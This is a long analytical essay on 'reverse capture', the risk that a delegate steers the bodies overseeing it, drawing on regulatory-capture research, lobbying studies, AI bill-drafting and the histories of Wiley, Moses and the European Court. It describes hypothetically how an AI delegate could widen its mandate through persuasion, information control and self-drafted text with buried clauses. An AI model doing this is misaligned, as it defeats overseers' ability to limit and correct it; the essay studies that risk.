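# Reverse capture: how a highly persuasive delegate could shape the bodies that oversee it

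## Delegates, overseers and the idea of capture

Reverse capture occurs when an agent steers the governing body that delegated authority to it, and so ends up with wider powers or looser limits than the public interest would justify. The agent can be a government department, a general or a central bank. The case of most concern today is a future AI system that runs a public task and argues better than the people who supervise it. Since the 1950s, scholars have studied a related problem, in which a company sways the agency that regulates it, and most of their vocabulary also applies to reverse capture.

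*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a dispute over credit card fees that illustrates delegation, oversight and the idea of capture. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that its late fees broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this would subject Citibank only to the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its card subsidiary. Twenty-five states and several consumer groups backed Smiley before the Supreme Court, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC backed the bank. The Court deferred to the OCC but acknowledged that the agency seemed to have written the regulation because of the lawsuit. In 2003 the OCC proposed two rules to override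 more state law. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and although the great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, it changed some details and kept the core.

The OCC was a *delegate*, an agent that exercises authority granted by others, who can in principle narrow or withdraw it. The banking statutes set out its *mandate*, meaning its stated tasks, powers and limits. Its *overseers* included Congress, which wrote those statutes, and the Court, which interpreted them. An overseer is any body that sets, interprets or enforces a mandate, including the voting public. *Capture* occurs when the party being overseen steers its overseer's decisions away from the public interest. The OCC oversaw Citibank and was itself overseen by Congress and the courts. Most writing on capture is about the link between the bank and its regulator, but *reverse capture* would occur between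 the regulator and its own overseers.

It is unclear whether the Smiley affair involved capture. Kwak grants that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper, and that the OCC might simply have read the statute that way. But the OCC, a delegate, wrote a text about the reach of its own rules during a lawsuit, and its overseer deferred to it.

### Money, information and outlook

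The modern theory began with money. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry as a rule acquires the regulation it lives under, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out, though the idea has stuck to his name.)

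Stigler's reasoning starts from what the state, political parties and industry can offer each other. The state can coerce, which no firm can, and an industry wants that power used to provide cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, restrict substitute products and fix prices. A political party needs votes and resources. The industry can supply both through campaign contributions, fund-raising work and jobs for party workers. Ordinary voters would object if they looked into the policy, but for each of them the effort of doing so outweighs the harm the policy does them.

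Stigler's best illustration is the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. This pattern is consistent with competing interests shaping the limits, but it cannot show what lawmakers intended.

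This is *material capture*, which also covers officials who hope for better-paid jobs in the industry and agencies that depend on fees from the firms they supervise.

*Information capture* can happen without payment, because an agency often has to get its facts from the party it regulates and may lack the means to check them. Before the financial crisis of 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks calculate their own capital with internal models, and it hardly used the oversight powers it received in exchange. Too much information can also lead to capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who coined the term "information capture", observed that American agencies must take every submission into account, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complicated material.

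*Cultural capture* is Kwak's own subject, and the hardest of these to pin down. He argues that regulators lean towards positions that come from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. They need no bad motive, and may sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the country. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An employee of the bank's federal regulator was there too, and he said "No, I'm one of you" to a company executive who had mistaken him for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

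Kwak's evidence for the mechanisms comes mostly from experiments on people who were not regulators. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoons more than members of other platoons. In another experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Applying these results to bank examiners is reasonable, but it is still an inference, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven different descriptions of the concept and ten proposed mechanisms, which suggests that it is still unsettled.

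Money probably matters least for a delegate whose strength is argument. An AI system that ran a benefits programme, for example, would hold most of the data about how the programme was going, so its overseers would have to ask it for information. Its status could matter too. Kwak notes that people copy those of high status most readily in areas where it is difficult to learn for themselves, and overseeing a more capable system is such an area.

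### What counts as capture, and how much of it

People use "capture" loosely, often for any policy that an industry likes. Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, draw a narrower definition from the literature, in which capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers brings about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, an agency that persuades its legislature to adopt a good policy has not captured it, nor has an agency whose legislature adopts a bad policy without its influence.

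Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which the industry must direct regulation away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and by its own intent and action. They accept that this will miss some real cases, because they think observers see capture far too often. The intent requirement is hard to apply to an AI delegate. Its overseers might be able to show that its arguments moved them, and that the result was bad, without settling whether the system meant to move them. The two-part definition handles this case better because it doesn't require intent.

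Both definitions depend on "the public interest", which is a weakness. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals between them. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to state an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, but they do not choose a measure of it themselves.

Their most useful distinction is between degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than with none. Under *strong capture*, the damage is so great that the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is far less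 common. For delegates, the corresponding test is whether people would still choose to delegate if they knew how the delegate had shaped its own instructions. An agent that has persuaded its overseers to give it somewhat more latitude than it should have may still be well worth keeping.

Stigler had in mind industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A delegate that wants more freedom to act has reason to try the same with the limits in its own mandate.

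### What is reversed

A bank exists before its regulator and would carry on without it, whereas a delegate's official powers all come from its overseers. The usual warning sign in a system of delegation is an agent acting beyond its authority, but this sign won't appear if the delegate first persuades its overseers to permit what they once forbade. The process could also reinforce itself, since a wider mandate tends to bring more data and more contact with the overseers, both of which help the delegate persuade them to widen it again.

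Much of the current writing on AI and capture is about a different problem, AI companies' extensive lobbying on their own behalf. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, whereas Stigler's followers would have expected incumbents to seek strict ones. But most also thought that industry had not captured American AI policy by then.

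Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view and call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were shaping public discourse and evading existing law or interpreting it contentiously, and a common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These are counts of what journalists reported, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. The two studies therefore conflict less than their tone suggests, since this one catalogued tactics while the other collected experts' judgments about outcomes.

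In both studies the persuaders are people acting for a firm. A company that has its chatbot draft a letter to a senator is still lobbying in the ordinary way, only faster. Reverse capture starts when the system itself holds a mandate and its own arguments bear on what that mandate should be. The two cases will be hard to separate in practice, because a company that owns the delegate may profit when the mandate grows.

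### The routes to a mandate, and what kept them narrow

A delegate can influence its mandate through the legislature that writes it, the courts that interpret it (the OCC's route in the Smiley case), or the public, whose votes and complaints influence the legislature and sometimes the other officials. Human delegates have long been able to use all three routes, but ordinary human limits restricted how much they did. An agency head has only so many hours and can hold only one serious conversation at a time, so *throughput*, the amount of text or argument that a persuader can deliver in a given time, was low and expensive. Someone about as clever also usually argued the other side, as the 25 states did for Barbara Smiley, though this limit was never a guarantee, since she still lost.

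An AI system can hold a great many conversations at once, so it avoids the limits on time and audience that human persuaders face. If it also reached *superhuman persuasion*, human opponents could no longer match its skill. Superhuman persuasion means changing minds more effectively than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions, but it doesn't mean that a system could convince anyone of anything.

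For the public route, there is good evidence that human effort achieved little under the old limits. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns that had used mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. Most of the experiments compared the votes of people randomly assigned to receive the contact with the votes of people who were not. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, using face-to-face conversation, which should be the most effective form of contact. The average effect in those studies was zero.

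Earlier contact moved voters by about two points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the gain had vanished in the studies that measured again later. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have heard both sides, and most of them choose by the party label beside a candidate's name.

Campaigns did persuade voters in contests without party labels. In ballot measures, where voters decide a question directly, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average in party primaries was larger, at 4.5 points, but the estimate is so noisy that its interval includes zero. Nearly all of these contests were competitive, so Kalla and Broockman conclude that competition by itself does not cancel out persuasion. Careful targeting also helped. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 season to find the voters who responded. In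 one state, according to a short brief by Kalla and Broockman, this yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

Both exceptions make the estimate of zero less reassuring. Most voters attach no party label to the question of whether a bank regulator may override state fee rules, so it resembles a ballot measure more than a presidential race. The targeting that worked took money, staff and repeated experiments. Few human campaigns can afford that, but a delegate with high throughput might do it at low cost. Kalla and Broockman also leave open the possibility that somebody could write better messages than the campaigns did. However, three points is still a modest effect, and the experiments tested voters at home. None of them measured how much a skilled advocate can influence a legislator or a judge.

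## Influence by supplying legislators with information, labour and draft law

A lobbyist can achieve a lot in a legislature without changing anyone's mind. Lobbyists usually find a legislator who already shares their aim and do part of her work for free, such as researching the issue, counting likely votes, writing her speech or drafting the bill. Political scientists call this help a *legislative subsidy*. An AI delegate could provide all of it well before it became superhumanly persuasive.

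### Why lobbyists visit their friends

Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed the theory in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* to explain a habit that had puzzled researchers since the 1960s, when a study of American trade policy found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on their firmest supporters. Two older kinds of theory have trouble explaining this.

Exchange theories, which treat lobbying as a trade, typically of campaign money for votes, don't fit well with how interest groups behave. Groups buying votes should spend on legislators who might otherwise vote against them. Yet political action committees (PACs), the funds through which American interest groups give to campaigns, give most to people who already agree with them. The sums also seem too small to buy votes. The median contribution was well under $1,000, far below the legal ceiling, and one analysis implied that farm PACs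 had won votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each. Neither side can enforce such a trade, and exchange theories also can't explain why groups with no PAC and no mass membership get so much access.

Persuasion theories hold that lobbyists change legislators' views by sharing private information about a policy or about the voters back home. If so, lobbyists should approach undecided legislators, but they seldom do. It is also hard to see why a legislator would need lobbyists' long reports to decide how to cast one vote, when she can consult colleagues, party whips, committee reports and her own mail.

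Hall and Deardorff start from the premise that a legislator must work to influence a policy, for example by writing amendments, negotiating or questioning officials. Her time and her staff's time are scarce, and she cares about several issues, some more than others, so working on clean air leaves her less time for crop prices. The lobbyist is a specialist with time and knowledge to spare on one subject. Free help from the lobbyist lets her do more on an issue they both care about without adding staff. In economic terms, it relaxes her budget constraint without changing her preferences.

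This theory explains most of the puzzles. Lobbyists help allies because allies will use the help, whereas opponents won't and undecided legislators may waste it. There is no bargain to enforce, and a group without money can still offer research. The theory also predicts that lobbyists will favour committee chairs and others who get more done with each hour.

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think all three rarely hold at once. Their subsidy theory doesn't depend on how far argument can move legislators, which is a question for field experiments.

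### What a free hour buys

Suppose a legislator has 100 staff hours and two issues that she weights equally, so each gets 50. A supplier then offers one free hour of work on the first issue for every hour her office spends on it, which Hall and Deardorff call a matching grant. The office still spends 50 hours on that issue and receives 50 more, for a total of 100 hours of effective work. The second issue still gets 50, and the legislator's preferences have not changed.

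A supplier whose labour costs almost nothing can offer much more. If it provides nine free hours for each staff hour, it adds 450 hours to the same 50, making 500. The first issue then gets ten times the work it would have had without help, and the supplier does 90% of it.

These figures assume that the office goes on splitting its own hours evenly. In Hall and Deardorff's model that depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily the legislator gives up progress on one issue for progress on another. With equal weights and a match of m free hours per staff hour, their equations give this much effective work on the subsidised issue:

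A = 100 × (1 + m)^σ / (1 + (1 + m)^(σ − 1))

An even split corresponds to σ = 1. If σ is 2, the office responds to the nine-to-one match by spending about 91 of its 100 staff hours on the subsidised issue and 9 on the other. If σ is 0.5, the office cuts its own work on the subsidised issue to 24 hours, still gets 240 hours' worth of work on it, and has 76 hours left for the other. The same offer can therefore crowd out a legislator's other concerns or free up time for them.

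A supplier could also give a simple grant, a fixed number of hours with no match required. With an even split, 50 free hours would let the office move 25 of its own hours to the second issue. Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because only the legislator has a vote, a committee seat and colleagues who owe her favours, so her office has to put in some of its own time. This would limit an AI supplier too, because however cheap its labour, a legislator would still have to introduce the bill and spend hours getting it passed.

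Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested the theory on American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. Their model treats lobbying as a simple grant that increases a legislator's influence over policy generally, so other industries in her district gain as well. They measured how much each industry shared districts with large industries that had strong reasons to lobby. A rise of two standard deviations in this measure was associated with an increase in tariffs of 17% or 24% of the average, depending on how they measured tariffs, and nearly all of the effect came from an industry's neighbours in the same districts. Tariffs also rose for industries that gained such neighbours only because states redrew district boundaries, which makes a coincidence less likely.

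This is a working paper, and its evidence about the help itself is indirect because Serlin and You inferred who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations. If they are right, a supplier of such help can shift policy by changing which legislators have influence. A delegate that helped friendly legislators for years might raise their standing on every subject without changing anyone's opinion of the delegate.

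### Help for the overseers

Outsiders also subsidise legislators' oversight of agencies. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) examines the dispute over air quality standards that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in late 1996 to reduce smog and soot. Industry groups fought the standards, and health and environmental groups defended them. Hall and Miler asked 15 of the leading lobbyists in interviews how often each had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, or their staff. They then counted each member's substantive comments for or against the standards in letters to the agency and in five hearings. To identify allies, they used private ratings that the health coalition had drawn up more than a month before the lobbying began.

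Lobbyists on both sides mostly contacted their allies. Industry lobbyists had over three contacts with allies for every one with an uncommitted member, and almost six for every one with an opponent. Allies who heard from lobbyists more often also commented more. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical sympathetic member made about one comment if health lobbyists never contacted her and almost four if they contacted her 30 times. On the industry side, 30 contacts raised the figure from 2.5 to about four, and 80 contacts added ten comments. Contacts with undecided or opposing members had no detectable effect. Neither did industry's campaign contributions, which came to as much as $153,000 for a single member. One lobbyist recalled that congressional staff made "panic calls" just before hearings because they needed questions for their members to ask.

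This was one unusually prominent dispute, so the numbers may not apply to others. Lobbyists might also have gone to the members they expected to be active anyway, although Hall and Miler's statistical checks found no sign of this. More comments also did not lead to a different policy. President Clinton approved the standards in June 1997, although industry had about twice as many contacts with the committee as the health coalition.

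In this case outsiders helped legislators to challenge or defend an agency, but an agency could provide such help itself. Hall and Deardorff list executive agencies among the places where legislators get their information. An AI system that ran a public programme could write hearing questions for the legislators who defend it faster than any trade association, and then answer them when it gave evidence. Hall and Miler end by asking how democratic political control of agencies is if private subsidies determine which legislators exercise it. That worry would be greater if the subsidy came from the agent that legislators are supposed to control.

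*Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) uses a formal model to show that legislators can also draw subsidies out of a lobby. The policymaker in the model wants the right policy but doesn't know whether a proposed reform is right, while the lobby wants the reform regardless. Investigating costs money and so does enacting the reform. Suppose, for illustration, that the policymaker has 10 units, an investigation costs 6 and the reform costs 8. She can afford either one but not both. If she investigates first and the result favours reform, she will be 4 units short, and the lobby will cover the gap as long as the reform is worth that much to it. The prospect of this subsidy can lead her to investigate in cases where a richer policymaker, who would have to pay for the reform herself, wouldn't.

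A lobby's help can also leave a policymaker with less information. When she already leans towards the reform, the lobby would rather she did not investigate it. It can spend its money early on a study that reveals little, so that it can't cover a later shortfall. She then can't afford both her own investigation and the reform. This tactic works only because the lobby's budget runs out. A supplier with almost free labour could hardly claim to have run out of resources, but it could still overwhelm her staff with material, the danger that Wagner described for agencies.

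### When the interested party writes the text

In October 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to undo much of the "push-out rule", a part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms that stopped banks from using customers' deposits to trade in derivatives. Reporters had obtained draft language that Citigroup lobbyists had offered to lawmakers. According to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013), 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations. Lawmakers had copied two paragraphs word for word, except for making two words plural. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013) quotes a press report that the Treasury had objected while the bill was in committee.

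Dan Kildee, a Democrat on that committee, voted for the bill there without knowing that Citigroup had drafted so much of it. He later voted against it on the House floor, and said that members might have looked at the language more closely if they had known. Lobbyists don't have to disclose the drafts they give to legislators, so members and the public usually learn of them only through a leak.

The case also fits an exchange theory. MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) reported that the 70 House Democrats who voted for the bill had received, on average, 2.5 times as much money from banks as those who voted against it. This correlation doesn't show whether the banks bought votes or gave to people who already agreed with them, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

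Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NHPR that it doesn't matter where a text comes from, because the member who proposes it is responsible for it and has to defend it. That is a fair account of formal responsibility, but it works as a safeguard only if members understand what they are proposing. Kildee's change of vote suggests that knowing who wrote a text is part of understanding it.

Draft text is also useful outside the bill. Ellis and Groll describe how lobbyists for Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche, gave talking points to 42 House members, half from each party. The members submitted them with few or no changes to the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings. American judges sometimes consult that record when a statute is unclear. A delegate that wrote legislators' statements could therefore influence how courts read its mandate, even if it had no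 part in drafting the law.

A *model bill* is a template that an outside group writes once and legislators in many places introduce as their own. The drug company Merck worked on a similar scale for its vaccine against the papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. It drafted legislation, mobilised female legislators and doctors, and supplied much of the information. Ellis and Groll report that within a year 24 states had seen bills to make the vaccine compulsory for teenage girls, and that policymakers admitted relying mostly on Merck. The company stood to profit, but the vaccine prevents a serious disease, so it is far from clear that this was capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. Delegates inside government have also written their own bills. Robert Moses, a New York official, drafted laws that gave him many of his powers.

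### AI drafts and the people who check them

So far, AI systems write legal text when people ask for it, and they have no mandate to widen. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office meant to bring AI into every stage of lawmaking, according to Al Khawaldeh's *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (2025). The government was still developing the system in January 2026, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), in which the cabinet's secretary-general insisted that responsibility and authority must stay with humans. In a white paper summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government promises human oversight and puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". These are statements of intent, and they don't show who will check the text or how closely.

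Alberta used AI in the initial drafting of its Whisky Act, which the minister in charge considered a comparatively low-risk test. According to Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*, officials and legislative counsel, the government's own drafting lawyers, remained responsible for reviewing, revising and approving the text. Virginia's effort is broader. In July 2025, then-governor Glenn Youngkin ordered state agencies to use a tool from the start-up Vulcan Technologies, with the aim of cutting regulation by a third. The tool scans existing rules for ways to streamline them. McQue describes the order in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* and notes that no regulation requires a human to draft legislative text.

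AI can also sort the information on which lawmakers act. British ministers used an in-house tool called Consult on more than 50,000 responses about reform of the water industry. The government says the tool grouped them by theme in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). A delegate that summarised public complaints about its own programme would have a similar role, but with a conflict of interest.

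Much of legislators' use of AI is informal. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* (September 2026) cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that researchers at Edinburgh Napier and Chalmers universities found AI help in nearly 10% of Swedish parliamentary motions from the 2025–26 session. Such counts depend on recognising AI-like wording, so they can't show whether AI influenced the policy or only tidied the prose.

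In the US House, the Office of Legislative Counsel does much of the checking. Its lawyers turn members' ideas into formal legal text that fits existing law. The Swedish outlet Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, relaying interviews by Politico in August 2026, reports that requests to the office in 2025 were 72% higher than two years earlier. Congressional staff and outside organisations increasingly ask Claude or ChatGPT for the statutory text itself, and the lawyers often spend longer repairing it than they would have spent writing it themselves. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that the models have trouble determining whether a sum of money is legally a tax deduction, an exemption or a grant. A careless definition of "state" could exclude Washington, D.C. and Native nations from federal programmes. In June, one member's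 office published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded".

Some AI-written amendments in the European Parliament cite laws that don't exist, and legal experts needed two days to show that one piece of AI advice to a member was wrong, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. Parliamentary staff must disclose when they use AI, but members don't have to for speeches or amendments.

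Drafting has become much easier in both places, but checking has not. In the example of the 100 staff hours, the supplier's hours multiplied while the office's stayed fixed, and either the office or lawyers like these must find time for the checking. Better AI systems should make fewer crude mistakes, which would ease the lawyers' load but also remove a warning that currently prompts a closer look. The lawyers mainly check that a text is sound law, so a well-drafted clause that gave a delegate too much freedom could get past them. Members and their aides, who are already short of time, would have to notice it.

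AI can also help check draft laws. In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that flagged errors in draft legislation. The errors let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

### The case for the subsidy

Hall and Deardorff defend the practice they describe, arguing that members of Congress can't vigorously represent everyone on every issue and that outside help lets them do more. Congressional offices do have gaps in expertise. In 2009 the average House member had 16 staff to cover the whole business of government, and Lee Drutman, who worked on banking policy in Congress in 2009 and 2010, told NHPR that the staff he saw were stretched extremely thin. Without outside help, some bills would have been worse.

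Public-interest groups can use the same method, and it worked for them in the air quality dispute. Thirty contacts from health lobbyists led an ally to make almost three more comments, compared with about one and a half more for thirty contacts from industry. Even Marcus Stanley, a consumer advocate who opposed the swaps bill, distinguished a bank that writes its own exemption from a cancer charity that gives technical help on a cancer funding bill.

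The weakness of this defence, as Hall and Deardorff point out, is that some groups can afford to provide far more of this help than others. When an aide drops her work to take up a lobbyist's offer, the office neglects whatever was near the bottom of its list of priorities, and usually nobody knows what that was. Representation becomes less equal even though no representative has done anything wrong, so investigators looking for bribes under ethics rules would find nothing.

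Cheap AI labour could narrow this gap if poorer groups and legislators' own offices get it too. The European Parliament is building its own AI platform for confidential work, and a group of House Republicans has a tool that tests whether bills comply with a Senate budget rule. With enough such help, legislators would need a delegate's drafting less, but they would still need the delegate's data unless they paid for their own inspections.

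## Human delegates that widened their own mandates

Harvey Wiley, Robert Moses and the European Court of Justice gained far more power than their overseers first gave them. Wiley, a government chemist, built support in Congress and among the public. Moses, a New York official, drafted his own laws and relied on wording that legislators didn't understand. The Court relied on legal reasoning that judges in other courts came to accept. None of them was superhumanly persuasive, so their histories give some idea of what a delegate can do with ordinary human abilities, and of what stops it.

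### Harvey Wiley and the food law of 1906

Wiley became chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture in 1883. His office studied adulterated food and published its findings, but it could not regulate anyone. He campaigned for about twenty years for a national law on the purity of food and drugs, and Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s. His opponents included Joseph Cannon, who by 1905 was Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country.

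Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, describes how Wiley beat Cannon. Wiley and his colleagues sent Congress large amounts of data from their studies and lectured around the country, until "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. More than a hundred organisations came to back the bill, including the American Medical Association, women's clubs, temperance campaigners, farmers and the National Board of Trade. Wiley and his associates then wrote the act, which Carpenter calls a sharp break with nineteenth-century practice. Cannon's allies deserted him one by one, and the Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 4. According to American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad*, the act put Wiley's own bureau in charge of enforcement, to his great satisfaction. That bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

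Carpenter calls this kind of power *bureaucratic autonomy*. An agency has it when its officials act as they wish and politicians and interest groups defer to them despite preferring something else. Autonomy depends on a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else in government can do, and on support from groups so varied that no single party or class can claim them. A politician who opposes such an agency has no good alternative to offer and will probably offend some of his own supporters.

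Formal powers alone do not produce autonomy. The Interior Department handed out billions of dollars in pensions, and in 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West. The department squandered the money, and Congress put all its irrigation projects under outside review. It also lost the national forests to the Agriculture Department, whose forestry bureau had publicised its work on a huge scale.

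Wiley's gains had limits too. The 1906 act gave his bureau only limited regulatory powers, as Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* points out, and the courts helped decide how far those powers reached. The government used the act to try to make the Coca-Cola Company take caffeine out of its drink. In 1916, four years after Wiley left office, the Supreme Court ruled that juries should decide whether an ingredient was harmful, and the government's attempt eventually failed. Congress did not greatly extend the FDA's powers over drugs until 1938, after a badly prepared medicine had killed about a hundred people.

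### Robert Moses and the bonds that never came due

Moses learned how New York's government worked as chief of staff to a commission on reorganising it. In 1924 he drafted the legislation that created the Long Island State Park Commission and the State Council of Parks, and he chaired both for nearly forty years, according to the National Park Service's *Robert Moses Biography*. *The Construction of Long Island's State Parks and Parkways* (Stürmann, 2015) notes that the bill had great public support because city residents now had cars and free time but few places to go.

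The new commission took private land through a state power called appropriation, and the landowners fought back. Professor Nerdster's *The Use of Power*, a blog summary of Robert Caro's biography of Moses, recounts the dispute. The legislature, one of the commission's overseers, passed a bill to limit the power, but Governor Al Smith, another overseer and a close ally of Moses, vetoed it, which helped Moses keep his mandate. The commission's lawyers dragged out the court case until money arrived to make the seizures legal. Meanwhile, Smith went on the radio during a hot summer and blamed rich landowners for keeping people out of parks.

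His most important piece of drafting came later. In 1933 Fiorello LaGuardia, the newly elected mayor of New York City, invited Moses to run the city's parks. Moses agreed on several conditions, including control of the Triborough Bridge Authority. A public authority is a body rather like a company that sells bonds to build something such as a bridge, then repays the bondholders from tolls. American authorities normally paid off their bonds, handed the bridge to the city free of tolls and closed down. LaGuardia expected Moses's authorities to do the same, and let Moses draft the bills for two new ones.

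Moses's bridges made far more money than anyone had predicted, Caro wrote in a *New Yorker* article reposted by lokirupaul (2021) as *The Power Broker III*. Payments on the bonds for the Henry Hudson Bridge's lower level were about $156,000 a year, which 1.56 million cars could cover at ten cents each. In 1938 more than 10.3 million cars crossed the bridge. At that rate the authority would pay it off in about ten years instead of forty, and Moses would lose both the bridge and the tolls. If he could keep the tolls, his authorities' yearly income of $4.5 million would support $81 million of bonds, which he could spend on new toll bridges.

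Under the first section of the original Triborough act, the authority would exist for five years and after that only until it had paid its bonds in full, and no bond could run for more than forty years. In 1937 Moses drafted amendments that left this section unchanged. Many pages later, in a section that appeared unrelated to the authority's lifespan, he added a sentence that let it issue new bonds to replace old ones and, at the same time, to raise money for any other corporate purpose. The authority could now replace its bonds every thirty-nine years and never pay them off. Reuben Lazarus, who had drafted bills for two mayors, recalled, "That sentence looked so innocuous." Caro believes the legislature would have rejected the change if it had understood it.

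The bonds also protected the authority from later legislatures. The current text of *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, published by Public.Law, contains a promise to Triborough's bondholders that the state will not limit or alter the authority's rights to run its project and collect tolls until they are repaid. Such a promise is a contract, and American courts restrict a state's freedom to break its contracts. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down the repeal of a similar promise that New York and New Jersey had made in 1962. According to Justia's summary, the Court would accept a breach only if it was reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. The ruling came after Moses had lost power, but it shows how strong the protection could be. A legislature can normally repeal its own laws, but this one had promised not to until the bonds were paid, and Moses could keep postponing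 that date.

He also gave powerful people reasons to keep him. Caro (1974) reports in *The Power Broker* that Triborough paid about $1 million a year in legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations retainers, which Moses distributed among political leaders according to their importance. Banks, unions and contractors profited from his projects. Newspapers praised him for forty years and could not easily check his claims, because courts treated an authority's records as those of a private company. As president, Franklin Roosevelt tried to act against him but had to back down when the public sided with Moses. By the late 1950s, Moses held eight posts at once, according to the NYC Municipal Archives, including a seat on the City Planning Commission, which might otherwise have checked his power.

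Moses lost the last of his power in 1968, after 44 years, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged Triborough into a new transport authority. Caro thinks the bondholders could well have won a lawsuit against the merger, which would have kept Moses in power. But Friedman recounts in the *Hypocrite Reader* that the threatened suit was mysteriously dropped. Few other governors could have counted on that, because the largest bondholder was Chase Bank, whose president was Rockefeller's brother.

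### The European Court of Justice

The governments of what is now the European Union (EU) created the European Court of Justice, and only they can change the treaties that define its job. Alter, in *Who Are the “Masters of the Treaty”?*, identifies three limited tasks they gave it: stopping the other European institutions from exceeding their powers, settling what vague European laws meant, and hearing complaints that a government had broken those laws. National courts could also ask it to interpret European law. The governments intended this procedure to allow challenges to European measures, not to national laws.

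Two rulings changed that. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) the Court announced the doctrine of *direct effect*, under which European law gives individuals rights they can enforce in national courts. In *Costa v. ENEL* (1964) it added *supremacy*, under which national courts must apply European law over conflicting national law. Neither doctrine was in the treaty. Lawyers for the member states had argued strongly against both, so the Court heard the other side, unlike the American surveillance court, which for most of its history heard only from the government.

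With both doctrines in place, a citizen could sue under European law in a national court, which could then ask the European Court what that law meant. The European Court would reply that it had no power to judge national laws, then describe the sort of national law that would be incompatible with European law. Federico Mancini, one of its judges, wrote that the national judge was "led hand in hand as far as the door".

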